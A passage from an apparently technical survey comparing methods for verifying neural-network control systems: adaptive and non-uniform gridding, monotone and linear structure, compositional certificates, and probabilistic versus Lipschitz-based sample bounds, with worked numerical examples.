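Adaptive splitting divides only the cells where the check is inconclusive, but it needs a valid bound for every cell. It saves the most work where the requirement holds with a wide margin. The largest system described so far that has been verified this way is the robot arm of Wei and colleagues, which has eight state variables.

With non-uniform spacing, engineers decide in advance where the cells should be small. The HCAS proof, which uses smaller cells near a collision, is the largest example here. This approach relies on knowing where precision matters, but a poor guess only wastes time or leaves the proof unfinished.

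Mulagaleti and Del Prete sample densely only near the boundary of the safe region, which cuts the number of samples by a factor of up to 18. Their method assumes a barrier function with slack in the interior and a valid Lipschitz constant for the closed loop. Their example has only two state variables, and the saving is likely to be smaller in higher dimensions, where more of the space lies near the boundary. On a grid with 40 values per axis, the outermost layer contains 10% of the cells in two dimensions, 26% in six and 46% in twelve. The same problem affects Lew and colleagues' method of sampling only the boundary of the starting set.

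Verification can need far fewer evaluations if the system is known to be monotone, meaning that a higher starting state never leads to a lower state later. The results from the lowest and highest starts then bound all the others. The lane-keeping loop x⁺ = x + 0.5·u is monotone because u never falls by more than 2 for each metre of offset. A car that starts at 0 metres stays there, and one that starts at 2 metres moves to 1.5. These two evaluations give the exact range of next positions for all starts in between, which interval arithmetic with four cells only approximated. However, the engineer must first prove the limit on how fast u can fall, which is another bound on the network's slope.

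The three rooms are also monotone, since a warmer room warms its neighbours. The hottest permitted start is 18°C in every room, and under the published equations, the rooms cool from there. The random disturbances are around 0.01 degrees per step, so reaching 29°C in 15 minutes is practically impossible. A single simulated run therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the 2.4 billion transitions did, but only if the system is known to be monotone. Salamati and colleagues deliberately assume no such knowledge. Aircraft encounters are not monotone, because moving the intruder to one side can change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn.

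Linearity is another useful structure. Samari and colleagues explain that one noise-free recording can determine the motion of a linear plant exactly if the recorded states and commands vary enough. A linear plant with 12 state variables and four commands could need as few as 16 transitions. But most plants in this field, including drones and turning aircraft, are nonlinear, and the recording doesn't cover the neural network.

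If a system is split into parts, the number of samples depends on the size of each part. Zaker and colleagues used 12,000 samples for a room and 18,816 for a vehicle with two state variables, and each calculation took about a tenth of a second or less. If the parts are identical, the result holds for a network of any size, even an infinite one. The method requires that engineers can measure how neighbouring parts affect each other while collecting the data, and that the parts' certificates balance when added together.

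The result for the rooms does not guarantee that each room stays safe. The proof counts a state as unsafe only when every room is too warm, and the combined certificate gives the rooms weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the second room alone reaches 13°C, which is unsafe for a room, while the others stay at 10°C, the weighted sum is about 141. This is below the 150 allowed for starting states, so the proof does not rule this case out.

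### Probability, slope and structure compared

Samari and colleagues compare three ways to extend conclusions from samples to unseen states when the plant is unknown:

| | Probability | Slope limit | Known structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must know | How to draw independent samples | A valid Lipschitz constant | The type of system, such as linear or monotone |
| Data needed | Many separate runs | Runs that cover the whole region | Often a single recording |
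| Number of samples | Does not depend directly on the number of dimensions | Grows exponentially with it | Small |
| Claim for a plant without random disturbances | Few violations, with a chosen confidence | No violations; certain with a grid, with a chosen confidence if samples are random | No violations |

For the probability approach, they give a sufficient number of samples as

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/b) + v + 1),

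where ε is the permitted violation probability, b is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and v is the number of coefficients in the certificate. The number of state variables n enters only through v. A quadratic certificate has 6 coefficients when n = 2 and 91 when n = 12. For ε = 0.001 and b = one in a million, N therefore rises from about 42,000 to about 212,000. The grid with 40 values per axis rises from 1,600 points to 1.7 × 10¹⁹, so it is cheaper than random sampling in two dimensions and impossible in twelve.

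Random sampling needs fewer samples than the grid because it allows exceptions. In six dimensions, 0.1% of the space has the volume of about 4 million grid cells, and the certificate's condition may fail throughout that volume. The closed loop might also enter the states where it fails much more often than random sampling does, so a 0.1% violation rate for single steps does not mean that 99.9% of trajectories are safe. Engineers can avoid this second problem by sampling whole trajectories.

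Adding a Lipschitz constant to random samples extends the guarantee to every state, but the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with dimension. Mulagaleti and Del Prete argue that if many random samples pass the check, any region that fails must have a small volume, so it cannot contain a large ball. Every failing state is therefore close to one that passes, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much the checked quantity can differ between them. Halving that distance takes about four times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

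### Which view bears which cost

Adding input dimensions increases the computation most for methods that round inputs to a grid. These methods need no Lipschitz constant, but they have to check every grid point that a permitted input can round to, however wide the safety margin. Adaptive splitting cannot reduce the number of checks, because a result at one grid point proves nothing about the next. When verifiers treat a table as the specification, the table's designers have already done most of this computation, but the approach is limited to problems small enough for someone to have computed a table.

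Reachability analysis can use large cells where the margin is wide, but each cell takes more computation and the method requires equations that model the plant.

The slope-based approach requires computation both to find the slope bound L and to evaluate the grid, and a loose L means more grid points. The approach is weakest when L is itself estimated from samples. The engineer must still evaluate the full grid, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate. A set of random runs might have supported a statistical claim with clearer assumptions and less computation.

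Measuring a probability is the only one of the five approaches that remains feasible with a dozen or more state variables, no model of the plant and no known structure. It avoids the grid only because it establishes a weaker claim, under which some unsafe states may remain in unknown locations.
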